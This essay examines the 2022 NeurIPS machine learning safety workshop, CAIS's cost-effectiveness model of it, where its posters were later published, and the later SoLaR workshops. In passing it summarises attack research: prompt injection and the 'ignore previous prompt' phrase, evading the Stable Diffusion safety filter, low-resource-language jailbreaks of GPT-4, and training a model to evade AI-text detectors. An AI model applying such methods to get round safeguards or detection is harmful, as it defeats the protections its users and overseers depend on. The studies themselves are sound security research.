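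None of the titles is about power-seeking, although Hendrycks and Mazeika gave power aversion their highest rating for both importance and neglect. They put adversarial robustness in the least neglected group. The posters therefore reflected what researchers were already studying more than the priorities of the workshop's first-named organiser, much as they had at Safe ML.

### Work the main tracks already took

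Ten of the monitoring posters are about detecting anomalies or inputs unlike the training data. Together with the 53 on robustness, they make up 47% of the workshop, and main tracks were already publishing papers on both subjects. *Is Out-of-distribution Detection Learnable?* was one of the main track's outstanding papers that same year (Agarwal, Oh and colleagues, 2022, *Announcing the NeurIPS 2022 Awards*). ML Safety Newsletter's earlier *MLSN 3 NeurIPS Safety Paper Roundup* opened with a comparison of the robustness of two kinds of image model. One of the workshop's posters, about an attack on Go-playing AI, later appeared in ICML's main proceedings as *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*.

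Nearly half of the posters, therefore, were on subjects that the main tracks accepted. Some of these papers may still have been rejected elsewhere, but the same would be true at a workshop on image compression. Any bias against safety topics would show among the roughly two dozen alignment posters and perhaps a few on interpretability or systemic safety. Even so, the main tracks did not always reject alignment papers. *Aligning AI With Shared Human Values*, by Hendrycks and several co-authors, was published at ICLR in 2021.

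### The estimate of what the workshop achieved

CAIS later commissioned models of the cost-effectiveness of several of its programmes, including the workshop. The models measure benefits in quality-adjusted research years, each roughly equal to a year of work on adversarial robustness by a research scientist of average ability. Three weights convert other people's work into this unit.

- **Type of researcher.** A professor counts as ten scientists, and an engineer or doctoral student as a tenth of one. After graduation, a student counts for about 0.67 on average, to reflect the chances of different careers.
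- **Ability.** Everyone at the workshop gets the average value of 1.
- **Relevance.** Adversarial robustness has a relevance of 1, trojans research 10 and work on power aversion 100. Research that CAIS considered to have limited relevance to safety gets 0.

The modellers then added up each participant's work over as much as sixty years:

*research years per participant = type × ability × ∫₀⁶⁰ (labour × relevance × productivity × time discount × chance of still working in AI) dt*

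The benefit of a programme is this sum with the programme minus the sum without it. In the modellers' introductory example, a $100,000 programme raises the relevance of 100 researchers' work from 0 to 0.01 for sixty years. This adds 0.6 research years per researcher, for a total of 60 research years, or 600 per million dollars.

The workshop had a budget of $110,000, of which $100,000 was prize money. At about $200 per participant, the total budget implies about 550 participants, including people who attended without submitting a paper.

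| Step | Research years |
|---|---|
| Expected participants, each gaining 0.6 as in the example | 340 |
| Weighting by type of researcher | 710 |
| Using the relevance values assumed for the workshop | 5,200 |
| Allowing for productivity, departures from AI and time | 360 |

Counting participants by type doubled the figure because so many were professors. The next step multiplied it by about seven, which implies that the workshop raised the relevance of an average participant's later work by about 0.07 on the scale where adversarial robustness is 1. The last step divided the total by about 14, mainly because the modellers treated research as 20% less valuable for each year of delay. They reasoned that young research fields grow quickly, so early work has more influence.

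The modellers also estimated the effect of the same workshop with prizes cut by three quarters, or $75,000. It would cost $35,000 and produce 250 research years, about 110 fewer than the real workshop, a loss of less than a third. The first $35,000 of the real budget therefore produced about 71 research years per $10,000, while the last $75,000 produced only about 15 per $10,000.

That comparison is even less certain than the main estimate. In the model, prize money works by attracting more entrants, and the modellers relied partly on intuition to estimate how many would enter at budgets other than the real one. They advised "healthy skepticism" about those estimates. They also gave no separate figures for the two halves of the prize fund, so the main estimate can't show whether paying for existential risk analyses did more good than paying for the best papers.

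The relevance values are the weakest inputs. The modellers asked practitioners what they believed participants were working on and how the workshop might have changed it, then adjusted the answers for consistency. They admitted that this was "not a robust method for estimating such an important parameter". They calculated that two plausible views about relevance could produce results that differ by a factor of more than a thousand. If the workshop shifted participants' work a tenth as much as assumed, its benefit would fall from 360 years to 36. The companion analysis, *Cost-effectiveness of student programs for AI safety research*, more bluntly describes most of its inputs as "imputed second-hand following a short moment of thought". The modellers recommended comparing researchers' publications before and after a programme with those of a similar group who had not taken part.

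A reader who examined the code raised doubts about a related event, an evening social on machine learning safety at NeurIPS. The model estimated that the event cost $5,200 and produced 150 research years of benefit, making it almost nine times as cost-effective as the workshop. The reader noticed that this required the social to increase the relevance of attendees' research by about 25%, from 0.206 to 0.2574, and found it surprising that one social could add half a research year per person. The code also seemed inconsistent, because it divided a total by 400 attendees while the settings elsewhere gave an average of about 312. The reader was not sure they had understood the code, and the workshop's inputs were explained more fully than the social's. But both estimates depend on the same kind of guess about how much an event changes people's later research.

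Even if the model is inaccurate, it is good evidence of what CAIS wanted from the workshop. All the benefit in it comes from people who later work on more relevant problems, and none from publishing a paper, getting it noticed, or rescuing it from rejection. By this standard, the 53 robustness posters were not a disappointment, because their authors were the people CAIS hoped to persuade, and a workshop full of committed alignment researchers would have had fewer of them.

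CAIS went on to favour socials, the cheaper format, at least in number of events. Center for AI Safety's *AISN #28* reports that CAIS helped to organise socials at both ICML and NeurIPS in 2023, with roughly 300 researchers at each. It held two more in 2024, at ICML and ICLR, according to *AISN #45*. That December it returned to NeurIPS with a workshop on the safety of AI agents, which accepted 34 of 51 submissions.

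## Where the papers of the 2022 workshop went next

At least ten of the 133 posters at the 2022 workshop became main-track papers at ICLR 2023. The workshop can't have contributed much to these acceptances, because the authors had submitted their papers to ICLR before the workshop's deadline. Other posters became main-track papers later, after their authors had time to use any advice they got at the workshop. Some well-known posters seem never to have reached a main track.

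### Two deadlines, two days apart

The ML Safety Newsletter gave 30 September 2022 as the workshop's deadline. The call for papers from ICLR supplies most of the other dates.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 21 September 2022 | ICLR's deadline for abstracts |
| 28 September 2022 | ICLR's deadline for full papers |
| 30 September 2022 | Workshop's deadline |
| 4 November 2022 | ICLR releases its reviews, and authors may start revising |
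| 9 December 2022 | Workshop meets |
| 20 January 2023 | ICLR announces its decisions |

An author who had finished a nine-page paper for ICLR could therefore submit it to the workshop two days later, with a chance of prize money. ICLR's rules allowed this because the workshop had no proceedings. Any poster that ICLR accepted that winter was already under review there when the workshop's submissions closed. In Jagielski's terms, these posters were copies of conference papers rather than early versions.

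The workshop could still have affected these papers in small ways. If its reviewers sent comments in October, authors could have used them when they revised their ICLR papers in November. Conversations at the posters on 9 December came too late for those revisions and could have influenced only the final versions of accepted papers. Neither the comments nor the conversations could have influenced the decision to submit to a main track.

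ICLR did not formally discourage safety papers. Its list of suggested topics for 2023 included "societal considerations of representation learning", with safety, fairness, privacy and interpretability as examples. ICLR also told reviewers that a valuable paper need not have state-of-the-art results. Papers on new safety problems often have no earlier result to beat, so this instruction should have helped them if reviewers followed it.

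### The posters that ICLR accepted

The table lists ten posters that appeared in the main track of ICLR in 2023. There are probably more, since authors often change a title between versions.

| Poster at the workshop | Subject | Title at ICLR |
|---|---|---|
| Interpretability in the Wild | Interpretability | Unchanged |
| Semantic Uncertainty | Uncertainty in language models | Unchanged |
| On the Robustness of Safe Reinforcement Learning under Observational Perturbations | Robustness | Unchanged |
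| Part-Based Models Improve Adversarial Robustness | Robustness | Unchanged |
| Revisiting Robustness in Graph Machine Learning | Robustness | Unchanged |
| Fake It Until You Make It | Anomaly detection | Unchanged |
| Broken Neural Scaling Laws | Predicting performance as models grow | Unchanged |
| DrML: Diagnosing and Rectifying Vision Models using Language | Diagnosing errors in vision models | The same, without "DrML" |
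| Deceiving the CKA Similarity Measure in Deep Learning | Comparing the insides of networks | Apparently Reliability of CKA as a Similarity Measure in Deep Learning |
| Steering Large Language Models using APE | Automatically written prompts | Large Language Models Are Human-Level Prompt Engineers |

Three teams changed their titles. Two reworded them substantially, while Zhang, HaoChen and colleagues (2023) only dropped "DrML" from theirs. Their ICLR paper has the same six authors as the poster.

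The count of ten accepted papers leaves out workshop papers that were submitted to ICLR without success. According to Paper Copilot's *ICLR 2023 Venue Overview*, ICLR accepted 1,575 of 4,955 submissions, or 32%. If workshop papers did about as well as the average submission, ten acceptances would imply that roughly thirty papers, nearly a quarter of the workshop's posters, had gone to ICLR first and about twenty were unsuccessful. The workshop papers' actual acceptance rate may have been higher or lower, but a researcher could count the submissions by looking up every poster by title and author in *ICLR2023-OpenReviewData*, a public collection of that year's submissions, reviews and author replies.

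The subjects of the ten papers matter more to the absorption claim than their number. Three are on robustness and most of the others are on monitoring. Only the paper on automatic prompts comes from the 24 alignment posters, and it was one of the five marginal cases. This does not show that ICLR was biased against alignment, because nobody has established how many of the other 23 were submitted there.

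### What conference review changed in two of the papers

Kevin Wang, Alexandre Variengien and three co-authors wrote *Interpretability in the Wild*, one of the best known of the ten. They wanted to explain how GPT-2 small, a language model OpenAI released in 2019, completes sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The correct next word is the indirect object, "Mary".

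The model has 144 attention heads, which move information from one word's position to another's. To find out which heads matter for this task, the team replaced the outputs of individual heads with outputs from other sentences and measured how far the model's preference for the right name fell. They identified a "circuit" of fewer than thirty heads in seven classes. Broadly, some heads detect that "John" occurs twice, a second group uses this to steer later heads away from "John", and a third copies the remaining name.

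ICLR's reviewers pressed the team on what exactly they had explained. The paper originally described the task as completing the sentence with "Mary", but the experiments measured only whether the model scored "Mary" higher than "John", which it could do while scoring a third word above both. One critical reviewer noticed the difference, and the team corrected the description late in the process.

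The same reviewer questioned how the team had compared the circuit with the whole model. The team had averaged the gap between the scores for the two names over many sentences and checked that the circuit alone gave about the same average. Averaging lets errors cancel out. If the circuit's gap is one point too large on one sentence and one point too small on the next, the averages match even though the circuit is wrong both times. The circuit looks considerably worse when the errors are added up regardless of direction.

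ICLR accepted *Interpretability in the Wild* but told the team to discuss the paper's limitations more critically and to stop overstating its claims. In the abstract on ICLR's website, the team still wrote of a task "that requires logical reasoning" and counted 28 heads, as they had at the workshop. The current preprint's abstract omits the phrase and gives the number as 26.

The paper was one of the first two on mechanistic interpretability in the main track of a top conference, along with *Progress Measures for Grokking via Mechanistic Interpretability* at the same ICLR. Acceptance helped make the subject respectable among academics. The workshop gave the paper an audience a few months earlier, but the criticism known to have changed it came from the main track.

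*Semantic Uncertainty* went further still. Lorenz Kuhn, Yarin Gal and Sebastian Farquhar wanted to measure how unsure a language model is of an answer. The usual measure, entropy, is high when a model spreads its probability over many different outputs. With language this can mislead, since a model may be sure of a fact and unsure only about the wording. Their method draws several answers to the same question, uses a second model to group the answers that mean the same thing, and calculates the entropy over the groups:

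*semantic entropy = −Σ p(c) log p(c)*

Here *p(c)* is the total probability of all the answers in group *c*. Suppose a model, asked for the capital of France, gives "Paris" a probability of 0.4, "It's Paris" 0.3, "The capital is Paris" 0.2 and "Rome" 0.1. Treating these as four different answers gives an entropy of 1.28, using natural logarithms. Grouping the first three leaves two meanings, with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, and the entropy falls to 0.33. The lower figure better describes a model that is fairly sure of its answer.

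After the ICLR paper, Farquhar, Kuhn and Gal published a journal version with Jannik Kossen in *Nature* in 2024, *Detecting Hallucinations in Large Language Models Using Semantic Entropy*. They now presented the method as a way to catch answers a model has made up, and extended it to longer texts by breaking them into factual claims and testing each one. The ICLR paper had already been submitted when the workshop's deadline passed, so the work did not rise from the workshop to *Nature*, as the poster and the article alone might suggest.

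### A rejected paper about Go

One of the workshop's posters, *Adversarial Policies Beat Professional-Level Go AIs* (2022) by Tony Wang, Gleave and colleagues, is known to have failed to get into ICLR. The team attacked KataGo, a program that plays the board game Go better than any human, by training an opponent solely to beat it. The opponent often won, even though it played so badly that human amateurs could easily beat it. The team presented the work at both the safety workshop and a deep reinforcement learning workshop at the same NeurIPS.

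The first version of the attack worked by getting KataGo to end the game too soon. Human players agree at the end which stones are dead and remove them, but the experiments used rules written for computers, under which any stone still on the board counts as alive. KataGo would pass while some of its opponent's hopeless stones were still in its territory. The opponent then passed too, which ended the game, and KataGo lost the territory around those stones.

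Many Go players found this unimpressive. In the Go forum discussion *Ars Technica article about go* (2022), KataGo's developer, who posts as lightvector, accepted the result as valid and possibly interesting to robustness researchers. But he pointed out that it did not apply under any rules people use and worked only when KataGo looked ahead very little or not at all. In a Reddit discussion started by xutw21, a critic objected that researchers should evaluate AI systems as people actually use them, instead of breaking one component in isolation. Adam Gleave, one of the paper's authors, accepted one criticism as fair and planned to attack KataGo with more search.

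The paper's public ICLR reviews were negative too, according to a member of the Go forum who had looked them up and posted about them on 15 November 2022. The member added that the authors were promising new experiments, and reported the following February that ICLR had rejected the paper. The posts do not include the reviewers' reasons. If these resembled the Go players' complaints, the reviewers objected to the conditions of the test rather than its subject. Attacks on AI systems had been a familiar topic at ICLR for years.

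The attack improved a great deal over the next few months.

| Version | KataGo's setting | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Safety workshop | Enough search to be near-superhuman | Over 50% |
| Deep reinforcement learning workshop | Enough search to be near-superhuman | Over 80% |
| Revised preprint, December 2022 | Superhuman | 77.6% |
| ICML 2023 | Superhuman | Over 97% |

The team also retitled the paper *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* for ICML. The more important change was a new attack that did not depend on unusual rules. The opponent lures KataGo into forming a group of stones that loops back on itself, then surrounds and captures it. Lightvector suspected that KataGo's network judges whether a group is safe by moving along it in each direction and counting the free points next to it until the group ends. On a loop, the network would count the same points repeatedly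 and rate a doomed group as safe. He estimated that this shortcut works in more than 99.9% of natural positions, so ordinary training does little to correct it.

KataGo's developers began adding looped positions to a small fraction of its training games (about 0.08%, according to one forum member), but versions trained against the attack still had the weakness. The attack also worked on other strong Go programs without further training, and human experts could learn to use it unaided.

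This was a much better paper than the one on the posters, but the workshop probably did little to improve it. Gleave had already planned stronger attacks in reply to a critic online, and by mid-November the team was promising ICLR new experiments. Lightvector wrote on 18 December that he had explained the problem with looped groups a couple of weeks earlier, so the new attack dates from about the time of the workshop or before it. The team could then submit to ICML within days of ICLR's decision, because ICML's deadline was in late January.

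The Go paper fits the absorption claim in one respect, because two workshops hosted a paper that ICLR rejected. But it lacked a main-track venue for only a few months, and ICML accepted it after the authors had answered the most obvious criticism. The workshops let them present the work in the meantime, which is useful but doesn't suggest that main tracks were closed to them.

### Papers submitted after the workshop

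The argument from deadlines does not apply to papers sent elsewhere in 2023. Di, Douglas and colleagues presented *Hidden Poison* at the safety workshop and at a workshop on trustworthy machine learning at the same conference. A year later, the paper appeared in the main track of NeurIPS under the same title.

One paper from the workshop described an attack that exploits people's right to have their data deleted. The attacker adds two sets of images to a company's training data. The first set is poisoned so that a model trained on it will misclassify a particular image chosen by the attacker. The second set is camouflage, which cancels the effect of the first. The company trains its model, tests it, and finds nothing wrong. The attacker then asks the company to delete the camouflage images. Once the company retrains the model without them, the model misclassifies the chosen image.

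The authors had about five months between the workshop and the NeurIPS deadline, so they could have developed the workshop paper into a stronger conference paper. Yet the two abstracts describe the attack in the same words and name the same image datasets. The authors may have added experiments or proofs, but any advice they received did not change how they presented the central idea.

Lubana, Bigelow and colleagues changed their paper more. In the workshop version, *A Mechanistic Lens on Mode Connectivity*, they asked why fine-tuning, the further training of an already trained model, often fails to stop it from relying on misleading cues. For instance, an image classifier might recognise cows by the grass behind them. They approached the problem through the geometry of training, in which each possible setting of a network's weights is a point in a very large space. Two trained networks are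 "connected" if a path between their points passes only through networks that also perform well, and linearly connected if that path is a straight line.

The workshop version of *Mechanistic Mode Connectivity* (2023) reported that linearly connected networks are mechanistically similar, meaning that they rely on the same kinds of cue. The ICML version states that networks which are not linearly connected rely on different cues, which is logically the converse. The workshop claim rules out a straight path between a network that looks at cows and one that looks at grass, while the ICML claim rules out two networks that both look at cows but have no straight path between them. The ICML abstract also opens with the geometrical question instead of fine-tuning. David Krueger, one of the authors, gave an invited talk at the workshop, so the team was well placed to get comments there. The ICML deadline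 was about seven weeks later, which was enough time to rewrite a paper but not to run a large new set of experiments.

Neither case includes an acknowledgement that somebody at the workshop prompted a particular change, which would be the best evidence of the workshop's influence. Both papers also belong to areas in which main tracks published regularly, so they might have been accepted there without the workshop.

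### The first twenty posters

All the papers discussed so far attract attention because they succeeded elsewhere. The first twenty posters listed on the NeurIPS schedule page give a fairer estimate of how many workshop papers did. The history of four of them has been traced: the 11th, by Skalse and Abate; the 15th, by De Bartolomeis, Clarysse and colleagues; the 16th, by Wiles, Albuquerque and Gowal; and the 19th, on safe reinforcement learning, by Zuxin Liu and colleagues.

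| No. | Title at the workshop | Later venue | Change of title |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 | The Reward Hypothesis is False | Conference on Uncertainty in Artificial Intelligence (UAI), 2023 | On the limitations of Markovian rewards |
| 15 | Certified defences hurt generalisation | None found | – |
| 16 | Discovering Bugs in Vision Models using Off-the-shelf Image Generation and Captioning | None found | – |
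| 19 | On the Robustness of Safe Reinforcement Learning under Observational Perturbations | ICLR, 2023 | None |
| 1–10, 12–14, 17, 18, 20 | Sixteen other posters | Not traced | – |

Two of the twenty papers reached another refereed conference and two apparently did not, so the share could be anywhere from 10% to 90%, depending on the other sixteen. Even if all twenty were traced and ten had reached a main track, the share for all 133 posters could plausibly be anywhere from about 30% to 70%.

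*The Reward Hypothesis is False*, a pure alignment paper, did get into a refereed conference, though not one of the three largest. It rejects the hypothesis that every goal can be expressed as a numerical reward, and considers rewards that are "Markovian", which depend only on what is happening now. Suppose a robot should clean and recharge, and its owner cares about whichever it has done less of. The right reward for cleaning then depends on how much cleaning the robot has already done, which a Markovian reward can't take into account.

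Skalse began the work after a researcher he met at a conference in 2022 told him there was a mathematical proof of the reward hypothesis. At the workshop, he and Abate announced that the hypothesis was false and proved that three classes of task could not be expressed with Markovian rewards. In *On the limitations of Markovian rewards* (2023), they gave exact conditions for when a task in each class can be expressed this way, and concluded that most cannot. The new title was much milder than the workshop paper's, which had to attract people walking past a poster. Conference referees may ask whether a title claims too much.

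The other two papers are about robustness and monitoring for failures. Main tracks readily accepted work on these subjects, yet both papers seem to have ended at workshops. *Certified defences hurt generalisation*, by De Bartolomeis and colleagues, compared two ways of protecting image classifiers. Certified defences come with a mathematical guarantee that small changes to an image won't alter the answer, while empirical defences perform well against known attacks but have no such guarantee. The paper reported that certified defences had worse accuracy, fairness and even robustness. It also appeared at *I Can't Believe It's Not Better*, a NeurIPS workshop for results that contradict expectations.

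Wiles and colleagues built an automatic search for a vision model's mistakes. An image generator produces many pictures of, say, a fly, and the search sorts the ones the model gets wrong into clusters. A captioning model then describes what the pictures in each cluster have in common. Wiles and colleagues called the workshop version a proof of concept. They had already posted *Discovering Bugs in Vision Models using Off-the-shelf Image Generation and Captioning* as a preprint on 18 August 2022, six weeks before the workshop's deadline, so readers didn't have to wait for the workshop to find it. They revised the preprint the following May but don't seem to have published it in a main track. Neither paper was about alignment, so prejudice against that subject is unlikely to explain what happened to them.

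### Papers that seem to have stopped at the workshop

Three of the better-known posters have no widely known main-track version, though such a version could exist under another title. There was a plausible reason to stop at the workshop in each case.

AE Studio won its prize for *Ignore Previous Prompt*, by Fábio Perez and Ian Ribeiro. Perez and Ribeiro named their two attacks "goal hijacking" (the model drops its task) and "prompt leaking" (it reveals its instructions), and researchers still use both terms. The attacks were simple, so a main-track reviewer might have asked for more technical novelty. But they also required no skill beyond typing, which was the reason to publish quickly. A company that wanted credit for discovering a problem had little to gain from another year of resubmitting the paper.

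Quick publication also mattered for *Red-Teaming the Stable Diffusion Safety Filter*. Javier Rando and colleagues examined the filter in Stable Diffusion, a popular image generator whose developers had published the filter's code without explaining how it worked. They found that the filter was easy to evade and compared each image with only 17 concepts, all of them sexual, so it let violent and gory images through. The findings were most useful while people were using that version of the software, and a conference paper would have come out many months later.

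*Two-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* is the most relevant of the three to alignment. Earlier work had found that people were no better at judging answers after reading one argument for the right answer and one for a wrong answer. Parrish and colleagues added a round of counterarguments, since a real debate goes back and forth, and still found no improvement. This negative result suited a workshop for people considering debate as a safety method, because it could save them from repeating the experiment.

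Some institutions treated acceptance at the workshop as an achievement in itself. Four Oxford researchers won a best-paper award there for *All's Well That Ends Well*, a paper on training agents to finish a task without causing side effects. The University of Oxford announced the prize as departmental news in *Best Paper Award at recent NeurIPS Workshop* and, unlike AE Studio, named the workshop in the first sentence.

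## The workshops on trustworthy and socially responsible machine learning, 2022 to 2025

NeurIPS hosted an online workshop called Trustworthy and Socially Responsible Machine Learning (TSRML) on 9 December 2022, the same day as its machine learning safety workshop. The two overlapped in subject, but TSRML's organisers started from harms that existing models cause, such as discriminating against disadvantaged groups and leaking personal data. Workshops with similar names followed in each of the next three years. The longest-running of them, SoLaR, aimed to bring together researchers on AI safety and researchers on fairness and ethics, who mostly publish separately.

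Five of the six organisers of NeurIPS's *Trustworthy and Socially Responsible Machine Learning* (TSRML) workshop in 2022 had helped to organise ICLR's *Socially Responsible Machine Learning* that April, which accepted 28 papers according to SRML (2022). Three had also worked on ICML's *Workshop on Socially Responsible Machine Learning* in 2021. The organisers described TSRML as "the first attempt" at closing the gap between researchers in security, privacy, fairness, ethics, game theory and machine learning. This is hard to reconcile with their earlier workshops, and with the diversity statement on the website of TSRML (2022), which mentions "this workshop series".

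The organisers recommended at most six pages but told authors that the limit was "not hard". Papers were non-archival, and authors could submit work under review elsewhere, for instance at ICLR, but not work they had already presented at a machine learning conference. The organisers distinguished TSRML from workshops on adversarial robustness, which in their view had no central theme of social responsibility. But of the six contributed talks in TSRML's *Schedule* (2022), four were about attacks or robustness, one was about privacy, one was about explaining models, and none was about fairness.

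### One paper at two workshops

Gosch, Sturm and colleagues gave the first contributed talk, on *Revisiting Robustness in Graph Machine Learning*, a paper that ICLR accepted that winter. They also had a poster on it at the safety workshop the same day.

The paper is about graph neural networks, which classify the points of a network using the links between them. Such a model might sort scientific papers by subject, partly from their citations. An attacker can try to fool it by adding a few false links. The attack succeeds if the model's answer changes while the correct answer stays the same, but with a graph it is hard to tell whether the correct answer has changed too. A physics paper with enough links to biology papers may really belong under biology. Gosch and colleagues used artificial graphs, generated by known rules, to determine when the correct answer changes. For most points in the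 graph, the standard attacks often changed the correct answer. All the models they tested sometimes kept their old answer when they should have changed it, which the team named over-robustness.

After a two-day extension, TSRML's deadline fell on 5 October, a week after ICLR's and five days after the safety workshop's. The team could therefore enter one piece of work in three places within about a week. A second workshop cost them little more than reformatting, and it had several possible benefits:

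- TSRML gave them a fifteen-minute talk, while the safety workshop scheduled no talks on accepted papers.
- The safety workshop gave them a chance at its prize money.
- If one workshop turned the paper down, the other might still take it.
- TSRML announced its decisions on 23 October, so any comments from its reviewers would have arrived in time for ICLR's November revisions.

The team probably gained fewer new readers than two workshops might suggest. Bo Li, one of TSRML's organisers, gave an invited talk at the safety workshop that day, and Dorsa Sadigh was an invited speaker at both. The team also didn't gain a second publication, since neither workshop had proceedings.

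The ICLR version goes further than the workshop abstract. Gosch and colleagues added a remedy, which gives the model access to the known labels of neighbouring points, and a proof that, for a newly added point, a model need not give up accuracy to become robust. They also softened their wording about two findings, changing "uncover" to "suggest". The remedy and the proof may already have been in the September submission, so they can't be credited to the workshops.

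Papers shown at two workshops matter for the absorption claim because they inflate any count of what workshops took in. Adding up acceptances at the two workshops would count this paper twice. *Hidden Poison*, the attack based on data deletion, also appeared at both.

### SoLaR's three editions

NeurIPS accepted 58 of 167 workshop proposals in 2023 (NeurIPS, 2023), including one for Socially Responsible Language Modelling Research, or SoLaR. The workshop met on 16 December and had twelve organisers (NeurIPS, *Socially Responsible Language Modelling Research (SoLaR)*, 2023). They included David Krueger and Samuel Bowman, who had both spoken at the 2022 safety workshop, and Su Lin Blodgett, known for criticising how researchers study bias in language technology.

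The invited speakers also came from both sides. Deborah Raji spoke about evaluating real-world harms, and Andy Zou spoke about "universal jailbreaks", strings of text that bypass the safety training of many models. The economist Anton Korinek discussed economic disruption.

The 2023 description listed fairness, equity, accountability, transparency and safety as shared commitments, without presenting them as the concerns of separate groups. The organisers were more explicit in NeurIPS's *Socially Responsible Language Modelling Research (SoLaR)* (2024), where they named collaboration between the AI safety community and the fairness, accountability, transparency and ethics community as an example of what they wanted to promote. Six of the twelve organisers had stayed on from 2023, and the newcomers included Yejin Choi and Maarten Sap, who study social norms and bias in language models.

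The panel that December discussed whether it is socially responsible to keep pursuing more capable, general-purpose models, a question on which the two communities often disagree. SoLaR (2024) lists the panellists as Yoshua Bengio, who warns of catastrophic risks from AI; Margaret Mitchell, a leading figure in AI ethics; and Jeff Clune.

For its third edition, SoLaR moved to the Conference on Language Modeling (COLM), a newer and smaller conference, and met in Montreal on 10 October 2025. The speakers listed in SoLaR (2025) again covered both subjects. Yulia Tsvetkov spoke on the safety and ethics of AI agents in health care, and David Duvenaud on how institutions and states might seek power once AI surpasses people.

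The submission rules hardly changed between the last two editions. Papers could be up to five pages long, at least two reviewers read each one, and SoLaR published no proceedings. In 2024 authors could submit the same paper to NeurIPS or ICLR. The workshop's deadline was 14 September and its decisions came on 9 October, about a week after ICLR's deadline, so anyone who submitted to both did so before seeing the workshop's reviews. SoLaR's *Submission Guide* (2025) allowed concurrent submission to COLM and NeurIPS.

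Both calls excluded scientific papers that had already appeared at an archival venue, but allowed previously published papers in philosophy, law or policy as long as the venue was not one of the main machine learning ones. A lawyer with an article already in print could use SoLaR to reach engineers, and main-track acceptance was irrelevant.

Philosophers, lawyers and policy researchers also had a separate track with its own reviewers. The organisers suggested it for any paper that would suit FAccT or AIES, the two main conferences on the ethics of AI. This kept legal papers away from reviewers who wanted experiments, but it also meant that a workshop intended to bring communities together sent some of their papers to different reviewers. The tracks were divided by method, not strictly by safety and ethics, so an experiment on gender bias belonged in the technical track and a philosophical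 paper on alignment in the other.

### What SoLaR accepted in 2023

The organisers published lists of accepted papers but no submission totals, so outsiders cannot calculate SoLaR's acceptance rate. The 2023 list has 60 papers, 16 of them marked as spotlights. The table puts each paper in a single group based on its title and abstract.

| Subject | Papers | Spotlights |
|---|---|---|
| Alignment, oversight and tests of advanced systems | 14 | 5 |
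| Bias, fairness and hateful speech | 10 | 1 |
| Interpretability | 8 | 2 |
| Attacks, robustness and watermarks | 7 | 3 |
| Governance, data and accountability | 7 | 2 |
| Reliability and uncertainty | 5 | 1 |
| Privacy | 4 | 1 |
| Other | 5 | 1 |

No subject dominated the way adversarial examples had at Safe ML. On a strict count, alignment made up 23% of papers, a larger share than at either earlier safety workshop, although a looser sorting could move three or four papers in or out of the group. Bias had ten papers but only one spotlight. It would have had two or three if every subject had received spotlights at the same rate, so the difference could be due to chance.

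The two communities presented at the same poster session but mostly did not write papers together. No one who wrote one of the ten papers on bias also wrote one of the fourteen on alignment. This is weak evidence of separation, because fewer than a dozen people had more than one paper at the workshop. One of them, David Emerson, did work across topics, with two papers on measuring bias and one on software for inspecting large models.

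Some papers combined the two concerns. The organisers gave the best-paper award to one of them, *Low-Resource Languages Jailbreak GPT-4*, by Zheng-Xin Yong, Cristina Menghini and Stephen Bach. They translated harmful English requests into languages with little training data, and GPT-4 engaged with the requests and gave usable help 79% of the time. Developers had done most of their safety training in widely used languages. This neglect had long left speakers of other languages with worse service, a familiar complaint in AI ethics. Yong, Menghini and Bach showed that it was also a security hole for everyone, because anybody can use a free translation tool.

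### Where five SoLaR papers went

The best paper seems never to have had a main-track version, but it is widely cited in research on jailbreaks. Like the prompt-injection paper from the 2022 safety workshop, it reported a simple attack, and the finding would have been less useful the longer publication took.

Charlotte Nicks and six co-authors presented *Language Model Detectors Are Easily Optimized Against* at ICLR. They studied detectors that estimate whether a person or a machine wrote a text. They further trained Llama 2, a language model with seven billion parameters, by rewarding it when a detector rated its output as human and penalizing it for drifting too far from the original model. They scored detectors by how often they rated a random machine-written text as more machine-like than a random human one. A perfect detector scores 1, and random guessing scores 0.5. Less than a day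 of training lowered the score of one of OpenAI's detectors from 0.84 to 0.62, with almost no loss in the model's ability to predict ordinary text. When the researchers allowed a somewhat larger loss, the score fell to 0.30, meaning the detector usually rated the human text as more machine-like. The model also evaded detectors it had not been trained against.

*Language Model Detectors Are Easily Optimized Against* (Nicks, Mitchell and colleagues, 2024) had the same title at SoLaR and ICLR, and the two abstracts open with identical wording. ICLR's deadline was 28 September 2023, one day before the date NeurIPS suggested for workshop submissions and eleven weeks before SoLaR met, so the SoLaR poster was an abridged copy of a conference paper.

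The same calendar applies to *Understanding Hidden Context in Preference Learning*, an alignment paper by Anand Siththaranjan, Cassidy Laidlaw and Dylan Hadfield-Menell. It is about whose values a model learns, which is as much a question of ethics as of safety. Developers train chatbots on people's choices between pairs of answers, and usually treat those choices as if one person had made them all. Suppose 51 of 100 people slightly prefer answer A, while the other 49 find it harmful and strongly prefer B. The usual method favours A, because it counts how often each answer wins and ignores by how much. The three authors proved that, with more than two options, the method amounts to a voting rule called the Borda count, which gives people a reason to misstate their preferences. They proposed learning a range of possible scores for each answer, so that strong disagreement shows up as a wide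 range. Main-track reviewers at ICLR accepted the paper without help from the workshop's audience, and the conference published it in 2024 as *Distributional Preference Learning*.

Yuanshun Yao, Xiaojun Xu and Yang Liu presented *Large Language Model Unlearning* at SoLaR before it reached a main track. Unlearning means removing something a trained model has learned, such as a harmful habit or a copyrighted text, without retraining it from scratch. Correcting a model's behaviour usually requires examples of good answers, which people have to write or select. Unlearning needs only examples of bad answers, which are cheaper to collect. Yao, Xu and Liu wrote in the workshop abstract that, to the best of their knowledge, they were "the first to explore LLM unlearning".

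A year after the workshop, the paper, *Large Language Model Unlearning* (Yao et al., 2024), appeared in the main track of NeurIPS. In it, Yao et al. described their work as "among the first" and reported better alignment than the usual method in 2% of the computing time. They had about five months between SoLaR and the NeurIPS deadline, enough to run new experiments. The workshop may also have contributed to the humbler claim of being "among the first", since two other papers there were about unlearning in language models. One removed individual neurons to take away a capability, and the other examined how unlearning affects fairness. But the preprint had been online since October 2023, and rival authors or conference reviewers could equally have raised the objection.

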